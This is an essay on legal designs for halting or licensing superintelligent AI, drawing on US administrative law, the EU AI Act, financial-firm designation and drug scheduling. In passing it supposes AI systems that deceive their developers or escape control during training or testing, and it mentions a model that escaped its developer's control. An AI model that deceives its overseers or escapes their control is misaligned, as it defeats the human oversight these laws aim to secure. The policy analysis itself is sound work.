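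Congress can still let an agency define a statutory term if it does so expressly. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) discuss two paragraphs of the opinion that leave agencies more room than the rest might suggest. In one of the Court's examples, a statute requires that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission be notified of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the commission to define that phrase by regulation. The best reading of such a statute is that the agency chooses the definition. Such a delegation was never a matter of Chevron deference, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) explains, and it requires only that Congress supply an intelligible principle.

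A few words in a bill can therefore determine who controls the definition. If Congress bans systems that exceed humans "across most domains" without saying who defines those domains, a judge who thinks the developer's list of 23 domains fits the statute better than the department's list of 20 must use the developer's list. If Congress adds "as the Secretary defines those domains by regulation", the judge must accept the Secretary's list unless it goes beyond the statute or lacks a reasoned basis.

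Courts defer to agencies much more on facts and policy than on the meaning of the law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most federal agencies, judges must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". Findings made after a formal hearing must also rest on "substantial evidence". The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* confirms that the deferential standard still applies where Congress has delegated a policy choice.

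In practice the judge reviews the record, meaning the material the agency had when it decided, and the reasons it gave at the time. Government lawyers can't save a poor decision by offering a better reason later. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside a safety agency's repeal of a rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had doubts about the belts, but it never explained why it was giving up on airbags too. In 2016 the insurer MetLife got a court to overturn its designation as a risk to the financial system, partly by challenging the regulators' reasoning.

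Suppose an agency halted GPT-6 Astra because it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. A judge would check whether the agency knew of the 62.7% score from the other harness and had a reason for preferring the higher one, but would not rule on which harness was right. The agency could lose if it had ignored the lower score, even if the higher score were better evidence. If it had addressed both scores, it would probably win, even if the judge would have decided differently.

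### Private advisers and official panels

The judge will mostly leave the technical finding alone, so it matters a great deal who makes it. Many people would like that person to be a scientist outside politics. American law allows this within limits that depend on whether the scientist is a private adviser or a government official.

Private persons may not hold the final power to decide. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It objected particularly to giving power to people whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would govern. In 1940, the Court upheld a replacement law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government agency approved, rejected or changed them.

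The Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Consumers' Research*. A private company, owned by an association of telecommunications carriers, estimates what the subsidy fund will need, and the FCC sets the charge. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamps the estimates. The Court thought the FCC's rate of agreement didn't matter, as long as no estimate takes effect without its approval. The FCC's rules treat the charge as "deemed approved" after 14 days without further action, but by then the FCC itself has reviewed the figures and published the charge. A law that turned a private panel's finding into a halt merely because the agency had stayed silent would be much harder to defend.

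On this reasoning, a committee of company scientists could recommend that a rival stop training, but could not order it to stop. The FRONTIER Act's private inspectors are allowed because they only refer cases to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides them. Congress could still give a private group binding power by accident. If it banned every system that passes "the current version" of a private benchmark, a developer could argue that the benchmark's owner was changing federal law each time it revised the scoring. Congress could avoid this by having the agency adopt each new version by regulation.

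Congress can also make the experts government officials, but then the Constitution's Appointments Clause governs who appoints them. The president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may let the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under somebody else's supervision.

The Court applied this distinction strictly in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021). About 250 administrative patent judges, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, could rule on whether patents were valid, and no single superior could reverse their rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Preserves Patent Trial and Appeal Board* reports that the Court held, by five votes to four, that only a principal officer may issue such a final decision for the executive branch. The Court's remedy was only to let the director of the patent office review the judges' decisions,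 and he need not review every one, according to the passage quoted in Jones Day's *Supreme Court Arthrex Decided* (2021).

In his dissent in *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.*, Thomas (2021) reads the majority as holding that only a superior's power to reverse a decision now matters. If he is right, a Senate-confirmed official must be able to reject a scientific panel's finding about an AI system on its merits. Congress could not then copy the arrangement in an earlier case, where the Court treated certain military judges as inferior officers even though the court above them could not reconsider the facts if some competent evidence supported each element of the offence. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the official could overturn the panel's finding only if no competent evidence supported it.

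Giving an advisory panel's recommendations legal force can expose its members' appointments to legal challenge, as in *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025). The US Preventive Services Task Force is a group of volunteer medical experts. Its recommendations were advisory until a 2010 law made health insurers cover some of the services it recommends at no cost to patients, according to the opening of the judgment in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law*. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Task Force's members are inferior officers whom the Secretary of Health and Human Services may appoint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court's Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025).

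The experts kept their power but lost some independence. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025) explains that they are inferior officers because the Secretary can dismiss them at will and review their recommendations before they take effect. If Congress let a superintelligence panel's findings trigger a halt, the panel would need similar supervision unless the president nominated its members and the Senate confirmed them. The board in the Sanders–Casar bill avoids this requirement because it only advises.

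### The European Union

European law on delegation starts from the Court of Justice's 1958 ruling in Meroni. The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use can be checked against set criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a system of levies on scrap metal, and an Italian steelmaker called Meroni challenged its bill. Lawyers later applied the Meroni doctrine to the EU's own agencies, although those are public bodies.

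The court relaxed the doctrine in 2014, in case C-270/12. The United Kingdom had objected to a power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, which is selling borrowed shares to profit if their price falls. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability that national regulators had not adequately addressed. It had to consult another EU body first, and its bans lasted at most three months unless it renewed them. ESMA still had to judge how serious a threat was, but the court thought these conditions were precise enough for judges to enforce.

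A temporary ban on short selling is quite a good model for a halt to AI training. If an EU agency's power to order a halt were subject to a similar list of conditions, it would have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge. The comparison gives less support to a permanent halt, because one of the limits on ESMA's discretion was that its bans were temporary.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office, which does the work, is part of the Commission, so no outside agency holds any discretion. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to dangerous models, but it does not decide how to respond. Meroni probably doesn't fully explain this arrangement, since the ESMA case shows that a carefully drafted agency power can survive a legal challenge, but keeping the power in the Commission removed the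 legal risk.

Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. Judges there also decide for themselves what the law means, but defer more to the Commission on complex technical assessments. They check that the facts are accurate, that the Commission gave adequate reasons, and that it made no manifest error.

### Two draft clauses

The doctrines are easier to compare on actual wording. Suppose a bill contains the single sentence "The agency may halt dangerous AI." A rival bill has this instead:

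> The Secretary may order a developer to stop training, deploying or using an AI system after finding in writing that the system is superintelligent. A system is superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as the Secretary defines those tasks by regulation. Before making the finding, the Secretary shall obtain a scientific panel's advice and consider how well the system handles unfamiliar tasks, whether it can conduct AI research without human help, and how long it can operate without supervision.

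| Doctrine | Short clause | Long clause |
|---|---|---|
| Nondelegation | Doubtful, as nothing limits "dangerous" | Likely to pass |
| Major questions | Clear enough for one model, perhaps not for a whole industry | Likely to pass for systems within the definition |
| *Loper Bright* | A court decides what "dangerous" means | The Secretary defines the tasks, within limits |
| Private delegation and appointments | Depends on who runs the agency | Likely to pass, because a confirmed Secretary decides |
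| Meroni, if an EU agency held the power | Likely to fail | Better, but safer with a time limit |
| Review of reasons and record | Little to measure the order against | The finding must deal with each factor |

An agency might still win some cases under the short clause, because courts read a phrase together with the rest of its statute. If the bill's other sections dealt with weapons and loss of control, they would help a court interpret "dangerous", and the agency might then succeed against a model that had escaped its developer's control. It would be much less likely to succeed if it used the same clause to stop all training above 10²⁵ operations, because a company could argue that Congress would have mentioned so large a power.

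The words "shall consider" weaken the long clause. The telecommunications statute used the same words, and the dissenters in *Consumers' Research* said that such a duty hardly restrains anyone. The majority answered that the FCC's criteria were part of the definition, so a service had to meet every one of them. In the long clause the factors are not part of the definition, so a Secretary could consider all three and then disregard them. Congress could fix this by making the factors conditions in the definition. But if all three were required, a developer could escape the ban by making its model fail just one, for example by having it stop every few hours to wait for a human. Requiring any two of the three conditions would bind the Secretary fairly tightly and make that trick much less useful.

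## Licensing before development and designation by the regulator

Under the longer of those draft clauses, a developer may carry on until the Secretary makes a finding. This is designation, in which an activity stays legal until the regulator singles out a system or a company for special duties or a ban. Licensing forbids the activity until the developer has applied and the regulator has approved it. A regulator's failure to act therefore stops the developer under licensing but not under designation.

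The difference matters most when the regulator is undecided or short of staff. Suppose companies plan 20 large training runs in a year and the regulator can examine only five. Licensing would delay the other 15 at their developers' expense, even if all of them are harmless. Designation would let all 15 go ahead, and the public would bear the harm if one produced a dangerous system. Licensing also requires the developer, who has most of the evidence, to assemble it, whereas a regulator that designates systems must first find out that they exist.

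### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has published a fairly detailed licensing scheme. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the US government's AI Safety Institute into an independent agency that issues three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers who want to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Applicants must show how they would manage the risks and shut the system down.
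- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An application licence, for developers who build a product on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the product closely resembles a licensed one and adds no significant capability.

The compute licence would cover much smaller operators than the training licence. A data centre running at 10¹⁷ operations per second would need just over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, can reach that speed on paper. So many universities and ordinary companies would need a licence, though none of them could train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

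Models of any size would be prohibited from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environment or improving other AI systems. A board of experts could order a shutdown. In the version ControlAI wrote for other countries, the regulator could also withdraw a developer's licences and delete its systems.

ControlAI's later *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament in September 2026, contains no licences. It defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, subvert or get round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Developing one would be a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Work on lesser systems could usually continue unless the Home Secretary intervened. The Home Secretary could stop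 it with a renewable emergency direction of up to six months, even if the company had broken no rule. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

Most licensing proposals are modeled on drug approval. An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. *Certified Safe* (2024) points out that such a scheme can require approval for development as well as sale.

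The tests and the veto reinforce each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. They also have reason to be honest with the regulator, since their profits depend on getting the next product approved. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* adds that the drug industry had been largely opaque, and that the public learned a good deal about how drugs work through the FDA's demands.

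Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that FDA-style approval suits frontier AI yet. The FDA knows what it is approving because a molecule stays the same, whereas a developer can change an AI system's abilities by training it further or connecting it to new software. The FDA also knows roughly what to look for. For example, doctors have measured liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability from large trials. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Testers may fail to imagine the catastrophe that matters, as financial regulators did before 2008 when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices.

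Others object to approval itself. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs, though the White House chief of staff soon played this down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues in response that the FDA is too cautious because people blame it when a drug harms patients but not when patients die waiting for a good drug to be approved. The article estimates that late approval of beta blockers, which lower blood pressure, led to thousands of deaths a year. It also argues, as O'Shaughnessy does, that licensing favours large companies.

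The article then compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model is typically current. This comparison is unfair, because the drug figure starts at discovery and includes years of laboratory work and trials. The rest of the argument is quite strong against licensing ordinary models, whose benefits are real and whose failures people can usually repair, but it is weaker against licensing superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance and lawsuits depend on paying for harm afterwards, which nobody can do after a large enough catastrophe.

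### New Zealand's law on recreational drugs

New Zealand has tried licensing in a drug market that had already been running for years. By 2013 the country had between 200 and 300 unregulated drugs, and corner shops were selling party pills and other legal highs. Its *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* prohibits every such product until the Director-General of Health, advised by up to six experts, approves it. A product that poses no more than a low risk to its users should get approval.

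At first the regulator gave interim approvals to some products already on sale, because the scheme needed an industry to regulate. According to the NZ Drug Foundation's *Our psycho psychoactive legislation*, the regulator was short of resources and made few decisions. In January 2014 it revoked several approvals for products such as AK47 and Anarchy after deciding they were not low-risk. That May, Parliament cancelled the rest. It also barred the experts from considering animal tests, except foreign tests showing that a product is too dangerous.

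The permanent scheme seems never to have approved anything. A review by the New Zealand Ministry of Health (2019) found no approved products and no applications to make or sell them, and the ministry's *Psychoactive substances regulation* records none either. Companies could no longer use animal tests to show that a drug was low-risk, and the New Zealand Law Society's *Legal high act failing to meet objectives* explains that approval is possible only where an alternative to those tests exists. Officials still use the act to prohibit products. In June 2026 they brought large canisters of nitrous oxide under it, according to NZ Customs' *Tighter controls on nitrous oxide have come into force* (2026).

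The black market grew in the meantime. Convictions under the act rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, although the law was in force for less than half of 2013. Coroners provisionally linked 40 to 45 deaths to psychoactive substances. The act may not have caused all of this, because more dangerous drugs also became available in those years.

A licensing law can thus become a ban without the legislature intending one, because applicants cannot produce the evidence it requires. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would welcome that result for superintelligence. But a licensing requirement that starts at 10²⁵ operations also covers many commercial models, and the regulator would block those too if it demanded proof that nobody knows how to provide.

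Licensing is less likely to create a black market in AI than in drugs. A small laboratory can make synthetic cannabis, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. A developer trying to avoid the rules is more likely to move abroad than to train in secret. Other countries might then compete to have the laxest rules, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that European drug regulators, once less strict than the FDA, became stricter over the years.

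### An unofficial licence in Washington

The United States introduced something like AI licensing in 2026 without passing a law. Sen explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that President Trump's voluntary arrangement of June lets developers ask whether an unreleased model qualifies under a classified test of its hacking ability, and lets them give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Within weeks the administration had shut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 to only a few companies at the government's request.

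*What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House adviser, called this a compulsory licence in all but name. Nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to prove, so the essay predicted that the answer would be "no" until somebody wrote a standard. This prediction was too pessimistic, because Anthropic's suspension lasted less than three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But the complaint about secrecy is fair, because the administration reportedly completed a framework for these models in August and declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. When a lack of response counts as a refusal and the criteria are secret, officials can stop a company without giving a reason that a court could examine.

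### How the EU singles out a model

The EU's AI Act mostly relies on designation. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Articles 51, 52 and 90 set out the procedure.

1. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change the figure as technology advances.
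2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, notice can be due before training ends.
3. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its abilities. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the model stays in the class.
4. The Commission may also designate a model that the presumption misses. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the scientific panel. The panel may send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the class. The Commission may then investigate, but the act sets no date by which it must decide.
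5. A provider may ask for reassessment six months after designation, if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months.

Annex XIII lists what the Commission considers when it designates a model: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, test results, and how many businesses and other users the model has. The tests cover the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks, which would be useful evidence of superintelligence. User numbers would not be useful evidence, because a company could keep its most capable system to itself.

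The class is also defined by comparison with other models. A model qualifies if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, so the test identifies models that are among the most advanced without setting a fixed level of ability. The provider can continue working on a designated model but must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information and access and have a model withdrawn from the market, but the act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

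As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated a model by either route in step 4. The scientific panel could have sent an alert without outsiders knowing, since the act does not require it to publish alerts. The lack of designations is not very surprising, because the largest developers' main models already exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2026. The power is more likely to matter for an unusually capable model trained with less computation.

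### What happened to four financial firms

The United States has used designation for financial companies. After the 2008 crash, in which the insurer AIG needed a government rescue, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Congress authorized the council to put a non-bank firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the firm's distress or activities could threaten American financial stability.

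The council first screened companies by size, debt and similar figures. It then studied public information and other regulators' data, and asked the remaining companies for their own records. A company facing designation received written reasons and could have a hearing. Final designation needed the votes of two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, and the council had to review each designation every year.

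The council designated only four firms this way: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife's designation came about 17 months after the company learned it was under consideration.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation. The council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but for MetLife it assumed the distress and examined what would follow, without admitting that it had changed its approach. The judge also found that the council had not properly estimated the losses to other firms and should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018.

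An AI regulator could easily make the same mistakes. It might assume that a superintelligent system disobeys, describe the disaster that follows, and never estimate how likely disobedience is. A statute should therefore state whether the regulator must estimate that probability and whether it must weigh the developer's costs. If the statute doesn't address these questions, a judge may require both.

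The council released GE Capital in June 2016, after its parent had sold most of the business. Designation worked well here, because the company gave up what had made it dangerous. The council released AIG in 2017, after it too had become much smaller. In 2018 it released Prudential, the last designated firm, even though Prudential had grown since its designation. This suggests that the release had more to do with a change in the members' views than with a change in the company's business. A halt that depends on designation could end in the same way after a change of government.

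The council designated companies rather than products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour the same approach for AI, with rules for large developers instead of particular models. A company's general duties would then apply without the regulator first having to decide whether a modified model counts as a new one. But an order to halt would still have to identify the system or training run, unless the regulator meant to close the whole company.

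### Before training or before release

The heads of the leading AI companies accept some form of review, but mostly at release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests, according to Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026). TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry-funded body that would review models up to 30 days before release, with review voluntary at first. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would give the government less power than Amodei proposed in his essay. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before suspending a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

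A licence meant to prevent superintelligence must cover the training run. Review at release makes sense if the danger is that customers will misuse a model, for example to build weapons, but it comes too late if the system could deceive its developers or escape during training or testing. Theft is another reason to act early because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, thieves could copy an unreleased model and run it themselves, whereas an unapproved drug on a shelf endangers hardly anyone.

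Drug law is a poor guide to licensing the development of superintelligence. A company must notify the FDA before it tests a drug on people, but it may generally begin after 30 days if the agency has not objected. Only selling the drug requires the agency's explicit approval. The looser rule for trials is reasonable because a bad drug trial harms a limited number of volunteers, whereas with superintelligence the experiment itself may be the greatest danger.

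A regulator that licenses a training run must decide before there is a system to test. It can examine the developer's earlier models, planned computation and safety plan, but these only support a forecast. A licence could therefore approve the run in stages. If a developer wanted to go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, the regulator could require a stop for testing each time the total doubled. That would make six stops, at 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times 10²⁵. Each stop would leave expensive chips idle or busy with other work, and the system's ability could still jump unexpectedly between stops.

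### Combining the two

A mixed law requires developers to apply for approval of systems above a compute threshold and lets the regulator call in systems below it for review. Britain uses a similar design for company takeovers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers need approval for certain acquisitions in sensitive sectors, including AI, and ministers can call in others that raise national security concerns.

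| Case | Licensing above 10²⁵ | Designation | Mixed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations | Waits for approval | Starts at once | Waits for approval |
| A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ that proves unusually good at hacking | Outside the law | Regulator may halt it | Regulator may halt it |
| A licensed model that new software makes much more capable | Depends on the licence | Regulator may halt it | Regulator may halt it |
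| The regulator is overworked | Large runs wait | Everything continues | Large runs wait, small ones continue |

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants to keep AI below superintelligence, proposes a stricter version in *Keep the Future Human*. Developers would register training runs above 10²⁵ operations. For a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, they would need approval of a safety plan before training and of a full safety case before deployment. The law would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations until an international agreement raised the limit. The middle tier is the weak point, because nobody can be sure a model will have all three qualities before it is trained. Requiring developers to apply for approval above a compute threshold avoids this problem, though it will also cover some harmless models.

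Aguirre's way of counting computation would close one loophole in such a threshold. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, may be far more capable than one would expect from its own training run. Aguirre therefore adds the computation used to train the large model to the small model's total. A model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ operations on the outputs of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would count as 5.4 × 10²⁵, and its developer would have to apply.

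A timid or badly informed regulator may never use its power to call in smaller systems, which is the usual weakness of designation. The law could require the regulator either to open a case whenever its scientific panel asks for one or to publish its reasons for refusing.

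## Controlled substance scheduling as a model

American drug law already has a procedure for ruling on new dangers case by case. Chemists keep inventing drugs that no statute mentions, and the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 lets officials ban them without going back to Congress. This is designation, the reverse of New Zealand's rule that every new drug needs approval. More than fifty years of enforcement show how the act performs.

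### How officials list a drug

The act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules. Schedule I, which includes heroin and LSD, carries the heaviest penalties. Officials may place a drug there only if it has a high potential for abuse, has no "currently accepted medical use" in the United States, and is not accepted as safe even under medical supervision. Drugs in the other four schedules have an accepted medical use. Their potential for abuse falls from Schedule II, which includes fentanyl, to Schedule V, which includes medicines with small amounts of codeine.

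Under a literal reading of these criteria, a drug with no medical use and only a modest potential for abuse fits none of the five schedules. An AI law with graded classes would have the same gap if its strictest class required two properties that do not always occur together.

The Attorney General has the power to list drugs and has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department. The United States Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2023) sets out the procedure. The DEA may open a case on its own initiative, at the request of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), or on a petition from any interested party. It gathers data and then asks HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation.

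The DEA must consider eight factors: the drug's potential for abuse, its pharmacological effect, the state of scientific knowledge about it, its history of abuse, the scope of that abuse, the risk to public health, its tendency to cause dependence, and whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on a schedule. The health department fully assesses the five factors that don't concern abuse, and assesses only the scientific aspects of the three that do.

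The health department's recommendation binds the DEA on scientific and medical matters. If the department recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA may not control it. If it recommends control, the DEA must still decide whether the evidence is substantial, and then make a formal rule with an opportunity for a hearing. Anyone aggrieved by the rule can challenge it in a federal court of appeals. Britain's drug advisers, by contrast, can only advise, and a minister dismissed one of them in 2009.

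Congress divided the work deliberately. The legal scholar Marks (2025) cites a congressman who said in 1970 that the binding recommendation addressed concerns among scientists and doctors about giving the Attorney General the final say.

The health department's advice seems to influence the DEA's decisions. High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* describes an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office of 208 substances on which the DEA acted between 2020 and 2025. The law required a health department evaluation for 95 of them. By the end of 2025, the DEA had made final decisions on 84 of those 95 and agreed with the health department every time.

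Such a record could mean that the DEA follows the scientists, or that the scientists tell the DEA what it wants to hear. Marks thinks they have sometimes done the latter. *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports his complaint that the health department "merely repeated" the DEA's conclusions when the DEA wanted MDMA (ecstasy) in Schedule I, although medical experts disagreed. That case dates from the 1980s, so it proves little about the recent 84. But the auditors also found that the Food and Drug Administration has no written procedures for its evaluations, so outsiders can't easily check how independent its scientists were.

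### Emergency orders

Permanently scheduling a dangerous new drug typically took 6 to 12 months after officials identified it, according to a Senate report cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991). Traffickers exploited the delay by slightly altering a banned molecule and selling the result legally. In 1984 Congress therefore let the Attorney General temporarily place a drug in Schedule I.

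| | Permanent listing | Temporary listing |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The findings for the chosen schedule | The Schedule I findings, and "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety" |
| Factors | All eight | History of abuse, scope of abuse, risk to public health |
| Health department | Can veto | Can comment |
| Procedure | Formal rule, with a chance of a hearing | 30 days' notice |
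| Duration | Until officials or Congress change it | Two years, plus one if a permanent case is under way |
| Court review | In a court of appeals | Only as a defence to a prosecution |

Daniel and Lyrissa Touby challenged this power after agents found a working drug laboratory in their home, where they had been making Euphoria, a stimulant the DEA had temporarily listed in 1987. Their lawyers conceded that "imminent hazard" was an intelligible principle, but argued that Congress must give more guidance when an official's decision creates a crime. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld their convictions. It did not decide whether Congress must give more guidance, because the required factors, the notice and the Schedule I findings were specific enough even if it must.

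The Toubys also objected that the same official could ban a drug and prosecute people for making it. The Court answered that the constitutional separation of powers applies between branches and does not limit how Congress divides work within the executive. On this reasoning, Congress could let a single department both halt an AI model and bring charges over it, though that might be unwise.

*Touby* helps anyone defending the FRONTIER Act, whose phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" closely resembles the drug law's test. It would give less support to an AI law whose emergency power copied only the words "imminent hazard" and left out the factors, the notice and the separate findings on which the Court relied.

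The restriction on court review would be harsher for an AI company than for the Toubys. To contest a temporary drug order, someone has to disobey it and be prosecuted, so a company would have to risk prison for its managers to get a judge to examine the order. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, thought the chance to contest an order at trial was constitutionally essential, so Congress probably could not remove that too. The Court was also considering a delay of at most 18 months, and Congress doubled that maximum in 2012. The FRONTIER Act's expedited hearing is fairer, and it need not delay enforcement if the order stays in force meanwhile.

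A more serious difficulty is that the three emergency factors mostly concern harm that has already begun. Under the statute, the Attorney General must consider actual abuse, diversion from legitimate channels and clandestine manufacture. This is reasonable for drugs, because officials can learn of the first overdoses while there is still time to protect other people. They might get no such warning from a superintelligent system, so an emergency test for AI would have to accept laboratory results and near misses as sufficient evidence.

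The DEA used its emergency power on 26 August 2026 against three opioids related to 7-OH, a substance found in the plant kratom. It had also given notice that it intended to ban 7-OH. The health department then supplied new evidence that kratom naturally contains a little 7-OH and may contain traces of one of the three opioids. In response, the DEA drafted a new notice with thresholds for those two substances, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of Justice Announces Updates to Emergency Scheduling Actions for 7-OH* (2026).

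A solid product would fall under Schedule I if it contained more than 1 milligram of these substances per gram, or if it contained less than 100 times as much mitragynine, kratom's main alkaloid, by weight. A product with 0.5 milligrams of 7-OH and 40 milligrams of mitragynine per gram would pass the first test but fail the second, because its ratio is only 80 to 1. The ratio identifies products that someone has deliberately strengthened.

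The Sanders–Casar ban on "precursor characteristics" needs thresholds like these, especially for deception. The kratom case also shows that scientists can improve an emergency order without having a veto, if officials consult them and are willing to revise the order.

### Close variants

Temporary listing still requires the DEA to know about a drug. In 1986 Congress added a rule for unlisted variants, called analogues. The question presented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) describes an analogue as a substance whose chemical structure and effect on the user are both "substantially similar" to those of a Schedule I or II drug. The law treats an analogue meant for human consumption as a Schedule I drug. The DEA does not have to rule on the substance first, so a jury may be the first to decide whether it is an analogue.

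Stephen McFadden had sold "bath salts", a name for synthetic stimulants. The Court held that the prosecution must prove knowledge, and Willamette Law Online's *McFadden v. United States* (2015) summarises two ways to prove it. The prosecution can show either that the defendant knew the law controlled the substance, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law. The Court sent McFadden's case back to the lower court.

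An AI law could extend a halt on one model to any substantially similar model. Otherwise a company could slightly change the halted model, rename it and start again. Descent would be a better guide to similarity than architecture, because two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in ability after different training. A new model would count as a descendant if it began with the old one's weights or learned from its outputs. Tests could then establish whether its abilities were similar too.

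A rule like the one in *McFadden* would also give developers a reason not to test their models, since a company that never measured an ability could say it did not know about it. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a legal duty to test would be more reliable.

It is hard to predict how the rule will apply, even to drugs. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) argued in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that neither scientists nor courts agree on how to judge whether two drugs have similar structures. Juries would probably find it even harder to judge whether AI models are similar. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by answering developers' questions about particular models before they train them.

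### Fentanyl and the limits of ruling case by case

Fentanyl has so many possible variants that officials could not list them individually. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed a whole class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, defining it by chemical structure. Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026), a blog post about GAO's findings, puts the class at up to 24 million chemicals. The 84 final decisions in GAO's sample average about 14 a year, and at that rate, deciding on 24 million chemicals one at a time would take about 1.7 million years.

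The order was due to last two years. Congress kept extending it, and in July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the class ban permanent. The extensions kept these drugs illegal until then, but officials never examined most of the chemicals covered. Some may be harmless or even useful, because small changes to a molecule can greatly alter its effect.

An AI regulator would face a smaller version of this problem, since users can make thousands of variants of a model once they have its weights. A class order could cover all of them. But the DEA's class works because a chemist with a sample can tell whether a substance belongs to it. "All superintelligent models" would not be a useful class, since somebody would have to test each model to see whether it belonged. "All models derived from this one" or "all models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" would be much easier to apply, though the second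 is a compute threshold.

### Cannabis and the difficulty of reversing a decision

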